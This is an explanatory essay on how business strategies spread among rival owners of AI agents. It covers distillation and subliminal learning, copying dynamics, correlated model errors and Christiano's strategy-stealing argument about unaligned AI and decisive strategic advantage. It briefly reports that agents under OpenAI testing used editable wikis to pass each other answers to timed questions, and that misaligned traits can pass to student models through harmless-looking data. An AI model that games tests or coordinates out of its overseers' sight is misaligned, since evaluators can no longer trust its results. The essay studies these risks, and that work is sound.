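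Tang and colleagues found that sharing the teacher's base model mattered much less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Students from different base models also picked up the teacher's preferences, and those with the same base had no consistent advantage. Outsiders seldom see these probabilities, but they will probably ask the teacher about more than numbers, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preferences can pass between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

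Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also mostly vanished when the student's opening instructions changed between training and testing. With no opening instructions in the test, the 50% for wolves fell to 13%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found the effect only with low-rank training, but Tang and colleagues also got it by training all the weights of a small Pythia model. Calling it an artefact of LoRA therefore seems too strong, but an owner can't count on every hidden preference surviving distillation.

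Suppose Harrow's agent favours one maker of bearings because Harrow gets a discount there. Tansley trains its own agent on the answers of Harrow's agent, after removing every mention of the maker. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that filtering by meaning may not be enough to control what a student model inherits from its teacher. Tansley's agent might therefore prefer the same maker, even though Tansley gets no discount, or it might develop a similar preference instead. In tests with thirty colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often moved towards colours related to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more than towards the favourite itself.

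The risk is greatest if both dealers adapted the same free open-weight model, which small firms might well do. It is probably smaller if Tansley distils a rented Claude model into a different one. None of these studies tested preferences between suppliers, and most of the evidence concerns preferences for animals. A more serious worry is that a teacher's misaligned behaviour could pass to a student in the same way, through data that look harmless. Tansley's agent might then no longer be obedient, even though Tansley had only copied a competitor.

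### Copying whatever is in view

AI agents left to themselves may not copy the most successful ones. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit some small German wikis, and used them to pass each other answers to timed questions. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the text written there under 1,201 of the usernames.

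The agents tended to choose pages in proportion to how often they appeared in the list of recent edits. If a page took up a fifth of the last hundred lines, an agent chose it about a fifth of the time. Pages that had attracted many agents in the past got little extra attention unless they were still visible. The agents picked their usernames in a similar way. If two in ten recent names contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it.

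De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the popularity of these words with a model in which nobody has any preference. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces, copying most of them at random from the last thirty names and inventing 7% of them. The most popular piece appears in 477 names in the model and in 432 real names. A word can therefore become very common because somebody used it early, even if it is no better than the others.

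A username makes little difference to an agent's test results, so the result doesn't show that agents would ignore success if they could see it. One company also ran all the agents, so no rival owners were involved. But the finding makes it harder to interpret a market in which everybody uses the same strategy. The strategy may have spread because it earned more, or just because everybody saw it first.

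### An experiment with owners who can grow or refuse

To test whether selection acts on owners or on strategies, an experiment needs owners who can keep their profits and choose whether to copy rivals' agents. Each of the studies above lacks at least one of these features.

Ten people each get a tenth of the capital and an AI agent that runs a simulated parts business. Capital determines how many orders a business can fill, so a successful owner's business grows. Owners receive real money in proportion to their final capital. Every round, they can look at their rivals' results and copy all or part of another agent's configuration for a small fee that represents the cost of switching. The researchers vary the copying lag between groups of ten and don't allow copying in some groups.

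After every round, the experimenters record each owner's capital, the configuration he uses and where he got it. From these records they can calculate owner shares and strategy shares, and use the Price equation to separate how much of a strategy's spread comes from growth and how much from copying. They should count two strategies as the same only if both agents also act alike in a test with new conditions, such as a harvest delayed by rain.

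With the growth rates of the ten-firm example (20% for the better strategy and 5% for the old one) and no fee for copying, the results after twenty rounds should look like this:

| Condition | Originator's owner share | Strategy share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| All nine rivals copy after two rounds | 12.7% | 100% |
| Six rivals copy after two rounds and three refuse | 17.2% | 96.4% |

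The last row shows why owners need resources of their own in such an experiment. In a simulation where every user counts equally, three users out of ten could keep the old strategy at 30% for as long as they refused to copy. Here the refusers' combined share falls from 30% to 3.6%, because the other seven outgrow them.

Several controls would help with the problems in the earlier experiments. In one version, owners should copy a random rival regardless of profits, to show how far a strategy can spread by chance. Each configuration should contain a harmless habit, such as an unusual greeting, to measure how much useless material is copied along with a successful strategy. The researchers could also swap the configurations of the largest and smallest owners halfway through some runs, to separate the strategy's advantages from the owner's.

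The researchers would need many groups. Owners in the same group influence each other, so a group of ten counts as only one observation. Pilgrim and colleagues likewise counted each run as one observation, and ten runs of the neutral version were too few to show whether a rise of 29 percentage points was real.

The experiment would also be worth running with a strategy that earns more for its user but harms everybody else, as selfish play did in the public goods game. Some people might refuse to copy it on principle. The researchers could count how many refuse, and see whether they keep refusing once their market share starts to fall.

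## Whether copied strategies become the same

In the ten-firm model, strategy A spread until every dealer used it. Real copying may stop sooner, and even complete copying can leave important differences between the dealers.

Two dealers have the same configuration if every layer of their agents matches, from the model to the goal. They have the same behaviour if their agents act alike under similar conditions, and the same results if they earn similar returns. An identical configuration should produce identical behaviour, apart from some randomness in a language model's answers, but agents built on different models may also behave identically. Identical behaviour can still bring very different results. If Harrow and Tansley both send out a van when a combine breaks down, the dealer with a depot next to the farm sells the belt.

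### When a strategy pays less as more owners use it

Farmers need a limited number of belts in harvest week, so when Harrow alone stocks early, it takes sales from nine slower rivals. Once most sellers stock early, few slow rivals are left to take sales from.

Suppose, then, that a firm using A grows by 20 − 20*x* per cent a period, where *x* is A's strategy share, while B still yields 5%. When only Harrow uses A, *x* is 0.1 and A yields 18%. The two strategies pay the same when

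20 − 20*x* = 5, which gives *x* = 0.75.

Below that share, dealers gain by switching to A, and above it they gain by switching back, so both strategies stay in use even though copying costs nothing. With ten equal firms, seven users of A would earn 6% each, but if an eighth joined them, each would earn only 4%. A dealer who looks only at last year's profits may make that switch anyway and reverse it a year later.

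When A has 75% of the trade, every dealer earns 5%, as they all did before Harrow's discovery. Average growth across the trade is highest, at about 7.8%, when A has 37.5%. A single owner of all ten firms would stop there, but ten rivals won't, because users of B can still earn more by switching to A, which yields 12.5% at that point. Copying can therefore use up the entire gain from an invention, except for what the early users made along the way.

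Stock markets are a good place to measure this effect, because a trading strategy's publication date marks when anyone can start copying it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 company characteristics, such as size, that academic studies had linked to later share returns. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that should do best and betting against the fifth that should do worst. The average return was 0.58% a month over the periods the original studies covered. It was 26% lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

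Some of this decline is not due to copying. Researchers who search through enough data will find some patterns that exist only by chance, and these disappear in new data. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that this could explain, and attribute at least 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Trading in the relevant shares also rose after publication.

Returns from the published strategies shrank but didn't vanish, and they held up better for shares that were expensive or risky to trade. The returns of a published strategy also began to move more closely with those of other published strategies, perhaps because the same investors were now using them all. These investors became more likely to lose money at the same time.

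A trading strategy probably loses its profits faster than most strategies as rivals copy it, because buying an underpriced share raises its price. But double-checking part numbers would keep saving a dealer money even if all ten dealers did it.

### Strategies whose parts depend on each other

Copying can also fail because the copier makes a small mistake. Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, models a strategy as a set of choices that affect each other's value. He leaves out the usual barriers to copying, such as scarce resources, and finds that complexity alone can protect a successful firm whose strategy everyone can see.

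Harrow's agent orders by the weather forecast and commits money immediately. Suppose these two choices affect growth as follows.

| | Waits for a signature | Commits money at once |
|---|---|---|
| Orders by the calendar | 5% | 4% |
| Orders by the forecast | 3% | 20% |

A dealer who orders by the calendar and waits for signatures earns 5%. If he only switches to ordering by forecast, the signature arrives too late and he earns 3%. If he only stops waiting for signatures, his agent makes its mistakes faster and he earns 4%. After either change he will go back, although making both would earn him 20%. Rivkin calls this a local peak, and firms that improve one thing at a time quickly get stuck on such peaks.

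Copying everything at once carries a different risk, because copycats can, in Rivkin's words, "suffer large penalties from small errors". A copyist who has a 95% chance of getting each of a strategy's twenty yes-or-no choices right will get all twenty right only 36% of the time. He still keeps about 95% of the benefit on average if the choices are independent, but he may lose most of it if they depend on each other.

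The size of the penalty depends on how the parts fit together. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) uses a milder formula, in which a firm earns something for each correct decision and something extra for each pair of decisions that match, as luxury branding matches small-batch production. If a strategy has ten equally important decisions, a copyist who gets one wrong loses a tenth of the first kind of income and, because nine of the 45 pairs no longer match, a fifth of the second. The copyist would still have most of the benefit.

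Harrow faces a similar problem when it opens a new depot, because it has to reproduce its own strategy there. Rivkin (2001), in *Reproducing knowledge*, argues that simple strategies are easy for originators and rivals alike to reproduce, while very intricate ones are hard for both. At moderate complexity, an originator with better information than its rivals can succeed where they fail. Moderately complex strategies therefore favour owner growth over lateral copying when the originator has that advantage.

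AI agents probably weaken this protection, since a rival who gets hold of the prompts and workflow can copy even the choices he doesn't understand. Complexity still protects Harrow from a rival whose warehouses and customers don't suit those choices.

### Private AIs that learn from different experience

Rivals may also end up different because each learns from its own past. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, models a market where every firm lets a private AI agent choose its business model. The agent has a catalogue of possibly billions of business models and a set of theories about what each would earn. It picks the one with the best forecast over a fixed number of periods, observes the result and updates its theories. It never observes what the other options would have earned.

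The paper proves that such a market eventually comes close to a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent then makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, and those forecasts are nearly right about everything that happens. The proof relies on strong assumptions about the agents, including that each one's set of theories includes a correct theory. Even under these assumptions, the forecasts can stay badly wrong about options the agents never try.

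In the paper's example, two firms can each make 22.5, 30 or 45 units. A unit costs 10 to make and sells for 100 minus the firms' total output. If both make 22.5, the price is 55 and each earns about 1,013. If one firm switched to 30 and the other stayed at 22.5, the first would earn 1,125.

Neither agent discovers this. Each initially expects much lower prices if it makes more, so it forecasts a profit of 837 from making 22.5 units and 778 from making 30. Both choose 22.5 and usually see a price of 55 (the example adds some random error), which raises their forecast for 22.5. The forecast for 30 never improves because neither agent tests it. The two firms benefit, since each would earn only 900 if both made 30, but their customers pay 55 instead of 40. With other starting beliefs, an agent could get just as stuck in a strategy that costs its owner money.

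The same process can make two identical agents diverge. Suppose Harrow's agent first tries early stocking in a dry summer and makes a large profit, while Tansley's tries it in a wet one and loses money. Harrow's agent keeps stocking early, and Tansley's goes back to waiting. Years later, both forecast their own sales accurately, but Tansley's is still wrong about early stocking.

If Tansley's agent could see Harrow's profits, it would have evidence about the option it gave up. Copying can therefore help an owner escape a bad habit, though it also removes a difference between the firms. A manager can also restart learning by adding a business model the agent didn't have. But the paper finds that she has less reason to do so when the firm is already earning well. It is never worthwhile if she thinks the disruption is at least as likely to end in a price war as in a return to comfortable profits.

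The paper also cites a 2017 review by Gans and Ryall, which it uses to argue that firms have strong incentives not to imitate each other. It suggests that each AI might find its own profitable niche. The model allows this outcome but doesn't predict it. In the worked example, both firms do exactly the same thing without copying each other.

Real language models have behaved alike in some ways and differently in others. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) put them in charge of five different competing firms. All five invested close to the amount that standard theory predicts, but the leading firms held back production. Average prices were 12% to 32% above the level at which no firm could gain by changing its own decision.

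Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programs submitted to data-science contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. As AI assistants spread, contestants wrote their code in more similar ways. For example, more of them started their random-number generators with the same number, 42. But their approaches to the problems did not converge in the same way. This may be partly because a contestant gains nothing by submitting the same solution as everybody else.

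### Evidence that different models make the same mistakes

Algorithmic monoculture is the usual name for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. People often worry that one unexpected event will make them all fail together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

In one model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest. Suppose two parts dealers want a mechanic and only one of three applicants is any good. A dealer relying on their own judgement ranks that applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. An AI agent that both dealers can use does slightly better, with 54%, 27% and 19%.

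If both dealers use the agent, one of them hires the good mechanic unless the agent ranks him last, so they succeed 81% of the time. If both use their own judgement, the dealer who chooses first hires him half the time. When the first dealer misses him, the second judges the two remaining applicants afresh and picks him 65% of the time, so one of the dealers hires him 82.5% of the time overall.

Each dealer still does better with the agent, whatever the other does. If the rival uses his own judgement, switching to the agent raises a dealer's chance of getting the good mechanic from 41.3% to 43.9%. If the rival uses the agent, switching raises it from 40.0% to 40.5%. Both therefore switch, and each ends up with a 40.5% chance, slightly below the 41.3% he would have had if neither had switched.

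The loss in this example is small, and a much better agent would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. It leaves open how large the loss could be in some other models.

Renting different models would help only if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. Good models agree on correct answers, so the researchers looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of tests, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different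 companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With twenty firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. But some of those applicants may just have been unsuitable, since every firm was filling the same job.

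More recent studies also found shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the fifteen models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

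Failures that affect every model at once matter most to a trade that depends on AI agents. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that fifteen leading models were all wrong on 3.3% of one set of questions, far more than expected from the correlation between pairs of models. The gap remained when the comparison included only one model from each company. But all the models failed together on only sixteen questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

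An owner who wants an agent with different faults may have to accept a weaker one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, but the correlation between leading and open-weight models was only 0.07. On one test, the leading models were also more accurate, so an owner who switched to an open-weight model would lose accuracy. On another, most of that advantage disappeared, so the owner would lose very little.

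All these tests have a correct answer, but a dealer choosing a strategy may have many good options. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on open-ended requests instead. When 25 models each wrote fifty metaphors about time, a large share of the metaphors compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across a hundred requests, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%.

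Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look alike on this measure. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, the threshold they focused on. The original study's pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Neither team collected human answers for comparison. In the new tests, the river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors about time. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

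Given that last finding, ten rival dealers who ask ten different models how to prepare for the harvest may well get the same plan, even if none of them copies another. A dealer is more likely to get a different plan if he gives his agent private records and tells it to find something his rivals aren't doing. Whether he does this depends on whether a different plan would earn him more.

### What decides success once strategies are equal

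If all ten dealers do end up with the same strategy, other things must decide who prospers. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece called these complementary assets, meaning whatever an owner needs besides the invention to make money from it, such as factories, a sales force or repair staff. Teece argued that when an invention is easy to copy, much of the profit tends to go to whoever has these assets, even if somebody else invented it. One of his examples was the British company EMI, which pioneered the CT scanner but lost the market to competitors such as General Electric that were better placed to sell and service hospital equipment.

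*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* describes a similar view in recent research on AI in business. On this view, a firm can keep an advantage only by combining AI tools with its own resources, such as data and routines, because the tools spread so quickly.

Suppose one of the ten parts dealers, Fairholt, starts with 40 units of resources and the other nine start with 10 each, so Fairholt holds 30.8% of the trade. Harrow discovers A, which again yields a steady 20% against 5% for B. If nobody can copy A, Harrow overtakes Fairholt in the eleventh period. If everybody copies it after two periods, Fairholt, which has invented nothing, sees its share fall only to 30.1% and stay there.

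Fairholt may do better than that. If its size gets it cheaper belts, so that it grows by 22% a period under A while the others grow by 20%, it will recover what it lost in just over two periods and own half the trade about fifty periods later. Fast copying therefore favours owners who started rich, because it removes the temporary advantage that would have let a poorer inventor catch up.

Rich owners can also better afford to experiment. In the *Strategy Science* model, a firm that can raise money cheaply is more willing to disturb a profitable routine for a later gain, as long as its manager expects the market to settle again without a price war. Fairholt might then also originate the next strategy.

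How safe this makes Fairholt depends on what it owns. Harrow can borrow money and rent computing power, so having them protects Fairholt only if it gets them on better terms. Harrow will find it much harder to match warehouses beside the farms or ten years of repair records. But an asset keeps its value only while the winning strategy needs it. Duvenaud's English aristocrats held much of their wealth in farmland, which cotton mills needed very little of.

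## Whether copying preserves each owner's share of influence

Fairholt kept nearly all of its share because every dealer soon used the same strategy. AI safety researchers have used a more general version of this reasoning to argue that humans could keep most of their influence even in a world with hostile AIs.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AIs, which pursue goals of their own, control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AIs. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AIs do, all hundred parties are in the same position and should expect the same result. Humans would then end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

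The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, as people can with money. Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he treats it as a reasonable default and lists eleven ways it could fail.

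### Finding a strategy without copying it

The term "strategy stealing" comes from a proof in game theory. Suppose two people take turns placing stones on a board, and whoever gets five in a row first wins. Having an extra stone never hurts in this game. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first could place a stone anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and use the same method. Both would then be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method. Nothing is actually stolen, because the proof doesn't require either player to have seen the other's plan.

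Christiano likewise assumes that a matching strategy exists. He explained in the discussion below his post that he imagines an aligned AI searching for good strategies in the same way as an unaligned one and finding something equally useful, rather than watching the unaligned AI and copying it.

Tansley's agent might therefore discover early stocking by itself, from the same weather forecasts that Harrow's agent uses, in which case Harrow gains nothing from secrecy. But if Tansley can learn only by watching Harrow, it will always be late, and some moves work only once. For example, once Harrow leases the last warehouse near the farms, Tansley can't copy the lease. Its matching strategy was to lease the warehouse first, which is no longer possible.

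*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund that owns 90% of the wealth and should be able to keep that share by investing as its competitors do. This could fail if the competitors hide their methods, or if the fund can see what they do but can't do it as well.

### Taylor's theorems

Christiano takes the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved two theorems about games in which each player chooses an action and the players then divide a total payoff of 1. One player can therefore gain only if others lose. The games are symmetric, meaning that if two players swapped actions, they would also swap payoffs. Payoffs may also depend on something nobody knows, such as next summer's weather.

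One theorem shows that a group can guarantee itself an expected payoff of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, regardless of outside conditions, if it contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players and knows how the others choose their actions. Here *k* is a whole number greater than 1. For example, if nine parts dealers face only Harrow, *k* is 10. Each of the nine chooses its actions by Harrow's method, so all ten expect the same payoff and the nine together expect 90% of the total.

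A smaller majority may get less than its proportional share. Six dealers facing four others are 60% of the players, but the theorem guarantees them only half. Four of the six can match the opposing four, but the other two have nobody to match.

A five-player game shows that players left out of an alliance can lose money to it. Each player starts with a dollar and picks red or blue. Everyone in the larger group then pays a dollar, and the smaller group shares the money. Two players form an alliance and pick different colours. Whatever the other three do, together they lose at least fifty cents, so they finish with at most half the money despite being 60% of the players.

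Groups without a majority have no such protection. Taylor's other theorem shows that in some symmetric games, any majority can take almost everything. Suppose there are a hundred ordering systems, and farmers buy only from dealers who use the most common one that season. Before each season, nine of the ten dealers secretly agree on a system at random. Harrow, the tenth, has a 1% chance of guessing it and would then get only a tenth of the sales, so its expected share is 0.1%. Copying last season's system doesn't help Harrow, because the others pick again each season.

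These are also only expected payoffs. If a lottery gave the whole trade to one of the ten dealers, each would have an expected share of 10%, but nine would get nothing.

An owner can sometimes avoid this kind of risk by copying the whole market. Taylor's previous post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, describes a case in which the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years and each colour needs a different solar panel. If 60% of all panels bought are for green light, an agent whose owner has no opinion can spend 60% of the owner's budget on those and the rest on panels for blue light. The owner then produces the same fraction of all energy whichever colour the sun turns. The agent can do this without predicting the colour, but it needs to know what everyone else is buying.

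### Ten owners with obedient agents

Christiano considers a failure to align AI the most important way strategy-stealing could break down. If humans can build powerful AIs but not obedient ones, the best strategies will be useless to them. Assuming that every agent obeys its owner removes this problem. Ten human owners with similar agents are also much closer to Taylor's equal players than humans and hostile AIs are.

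If all the owners quickly copy every winning method, they will roughly keep their starting shares, as Harrow's rivals did when they copied after two periods. Quick copying protects nine owners against a takeover by the tenth. Christiano adds that a large majority has the easier option of stopping a minority from doing something harmful. For example, nine dealers who see Harrow buying up all the warehouses could complain to a competition authority instead of buying warehouses themselves.

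Neither option helps one owner much against the other nine. Some strategies depend on having allies, and Christiano writes that a majority can steal a minority's strategies, "but not the other way around". For example, if most dealers prefer to trade with firms that share their politics, a dealer with unusual politics can follow the same rule and find hardly anyone to trade with.

Most of the other ways Christiano says the assumption could fail can also arise between human owners. Owners can bear different costs and want different things, and some may be more willing than others to risk a disaster.

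### Costs that only some owners bear

Christiano points out that people want more from their resources than future influence. If humans hold 99% of resources but spend only a tenth of that on influencing the future, while AIs spend all of their 1%, the AIs could end up with nearly 10% of the influence. He calls this a one-time advantage, and a majority might partly reverse it, perhaps by taxing savers.

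Whether reinvesting more gives an owner a one-time advantage or a growing one depends on how the other owners spend. Suppose all ten dealers use Harrow's strategy, which yields 20% a period. Harrow reinvests everything, while the other nine take out half their profits, so they grow by only 10%. Harrow's share rises from 10% to 21% after ten periods and 39% after twenty, and keeps rising. If the nine instead set aside half their resources to grow untouched and live off the other half, Harrow's share of the growing funds rises immediately to 18% and stays there. Christiano's description fits owners who set money aside this way, but people who live off their profits usually behave more like those who take out part of them each period.

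Scruples can also reduce what an owner gains each year. A dealer who refuses to mislead farmers about when a part will arrive loses some sales every harvest. Christiano accepts that strong preferences about how to gain resources probably break the assumption, unless the majority agrees to suppress anyone without such preferences.

Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's post, adds that small groups have less reason to pay for things that benefit everybody. If the dealers need a new road to the farms, Fairholt may pay for most of it because it has the most to gain. A small dealer can use the road and spend its own money on expanding.

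Human bodies and minds can also be a liability. An agent that serves a person may need to keep him alive to find out what he wants, so a rival who controls a dangerous virus can threaten him. All human owners share this weakness, but a ruler in a sealed bunker has less to fear than one who lives among his citizens. A rival could also change an owner's mind without harming him. If Tansley's agent does whatever Tansley's owner wants, Harrow's agent can defeat it by persuading that owner to sell. He could protect himself by talking to almost nobody, but he would be miserable and unable to run a shop properly.

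### Goals that are easier to pursue together

Some goals may put their owners at a disadvantage, however good their agents are, because owners with simpler goals can combine their resources more easily. Three dealers who only want money can merge and divide the profits. Three others who care about the village, the family name and old tractors will have trouble agreeing on what a merged firm should do.

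Christiano thinks people can mostly solve this problem. Partners in a joint venture can divide its earnings and each spend their share as they like. They can also give some partners a veto over certain uses of the money, or hold a lottery for control. These arrangements work best among people who trust each other, and rival owners often don't.

Simple goals may also be easier to spread by argument and to build an organisation around. A shareholder who wants higher quarterly profits can check whether managers deliver them, but it is harder to check whether a firm has been good for a village. Christiano worries less about organisations than about AI, because companies pay out most of what they earn as wages and dividends, so their influence ends up with people. Critics in the debate over gradual disempowerment make a similar point about who receives the profits.

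Shares of influence can also persist while the owners' aims disappear. Christiano considers this the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very particular wishes for the future could leave his land to his descendants but couldn't make them share those wishes. This doesn't trouble Christiano much, since he thinks each generation owes the next some of the freedom it received.

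### Threats by owners who don't mind ruin

Taylor's theorems assume a fixed total, but owners can reduce the total by destroying things. Christiano imagines a world where 99% of agents have one set of values and the other 1%, who have different values, threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't use the same threat to get its share back. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is.

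A threat can work even if nobody carries it out. Suppose only Harrow and Tansley are left in the parts trade, with equal resources. Either can start a price war, which gives whoever starts it a 60% chance of winning the whole trade and a 40% chance of ruining both. Harrow's owner mainly wants farmers to have somewhere to buy parts. He values a win for Harrow at 3, a win for Tansley at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. Tansley's owner values a win for Tansley at 3 and anything else at 0.

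Harrow moves first and can start a price war, wait or leave the trade. If it waits, Tansley gets the same three options, and if both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning. Tansley would start the war, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Harrow's owner can foresee this, so waiting is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to him. Starting the war is worth 1.8 and leaving is worth 2, so he leaves, and Tansley gets the whole trade without a war.

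Harrow had the same resources and options as Tansley, and its agent could have been just as clever. Harrow lost because its owner cared about what would happen if both firms failed. An owner can copy a rival's tactics, but to copy the rival's indifference to that outcome, he has to really stop caring or convince others that he has.

Christiano also mentions recklessness, in which an owner uses a profitable method that might accidentally cause a catastrophe. He doesn't consider this a big problem because he thinks extinction is much easier to cause on purpose than by accident, though he says that could change with technology. Accidents that cause losses smaller than extinction seem harder to dismiss, because competitors often take risks that could bankrupt them or harm their neighbours.

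### Leads that become decisive before the copy arrives

Copying can't protect an owner's influence once a rival has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough to achieve complete world domination. The copying lag therefore matters most relative to the time a leader needs to gain that advantage.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* uses history to estimate how long a technological lead must be to give a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). A thirty-year lead was probably not enough for much of human history, but it plausibly has been since the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough. The seven-month gap between American and Chinese models falls within that range.

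The review also corrects its author's original argument, which confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If Harrow is thirty ideas ahead and its rivals find ten a year, it is three years ahead. If they find a hundred a year, the same thirty ideas put it less than four months ahead. A leader that keeps all its ideas secret can still hold its lead in time, because its own research also speeds up. The review compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, even though the distance between them grows.

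Most projects also use public ideas. If 90% of a leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals advance using the same research, and the leader's lead in time shrinks quickly. The review concludes that a decisive lead is unlikely when many projects share the work, though a single company with 30% of the important research would probably have enough to gain one.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a leader that never attacks anybody and simply grows. In the ten-firm model, dealers with the same strategy grow at the same rate whatever their size. Advanced AI might change that, because an economy could turn its output into more machine workers, which would produce still more output. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

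*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *cY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *c* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *cY*, so an economy that is twice as large also grows twice as fast.

Owners can copy a strategy perfectly and still lose nearly all of their share of resources. Suppose a hundred people start with equal resources, and 51 of them agree to trade only with each other while the other 49 do the same. Both groups follow the same strategy, but the larger one grows slightly faster from the start. It has 58% of the total by the time it has grown tenfold, 84% when it has grown a hundredfold, and 98% when it has grown a thousandfold.

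The fifty-one might hesitate, because twenty-six of them could later do the same to the other twenty-five. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could prevent such a split.

Forethought takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. Lagging countries can copy what the leader had to discover, and firms in the leading country will want to sell their technology abroad. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying and gave up some income in the short run.

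In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an online discussion of the essay, one reader replied that leaks will become much rarer once AIs do the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The reader thought that even a small country could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and the others neither attacked it nor cut off its trade.

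This would stop departing employees from taking secrets, but rivals could still distil any agent whose services the leader sells. The leader could keep its best agents for its own use, but would then have to grow without the income from selling their services. A rich state could afford that for longer than a parts dealer.

### Can an obedient agent use a strategy its owner doesn't understand?

Wei Dai raised a different problem in the discussion below the post. Christiano wanted AIs to be corrigible, which roughly means that they leave their users in control and respect their short-term preferences. Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes about what they need, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will lose to one that plans freely for a distant goal. People may also be unable to tell their AI to use a subtle strategy because they don't understand it.

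He gave the example of a chess game against a superhuman AI. A human player may know that his opponent is taking better positions but not know what to do about it. His only hope is to hand every move to an AI of his own that plays directly to win.

Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something more like an order to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits than an order like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". An AI with the broader order can search for strategies as freely as any competitor. If the user expects his rivals' resources to prove more useful than his own, an AI that serves him well will try to acquire the same kind of resources.

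Wei Dai suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" in a narrow sense when arguing that his AIs would be safe, and in a broad sense when arguing that they could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow methods Wei Dai had in mind were steps in training, not a description of the finished AI. By preferences he also meant what users would want on reflection, which may differ from what they say. Another participant still found this confusing, because people may disagree with what they would want after long reflection, and so could be unhappy with an AI that acts on it.

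Christiano seems right that obedience need not make an agent less competitive. Tansley's owner can tell his agent to protect his share of the trade by any legal means and report once a year. The agent may then use a plan with ten thousand steps that he could never follow, though he no longer makes the decisions along the way. But if he wants to approve each step, Wei Dai's objection applies, because the agent can then use only plans he understands and act only as fast as he can read them.

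### A share of the trade without a say in how it works

Suppose none of these failures occurs and all ten dealers keep 10% of the trade. If only Tansley's owner brings back the manager's signature, and this returns his firm to its old growth rate of 5% per period while the others grow by 20%, its share falls to 2.8% after ten periods. His 10% of the trade doesn't give him a 10% say in whether dealers require signatures, although it might give him some weight in negotiating with the other nine.

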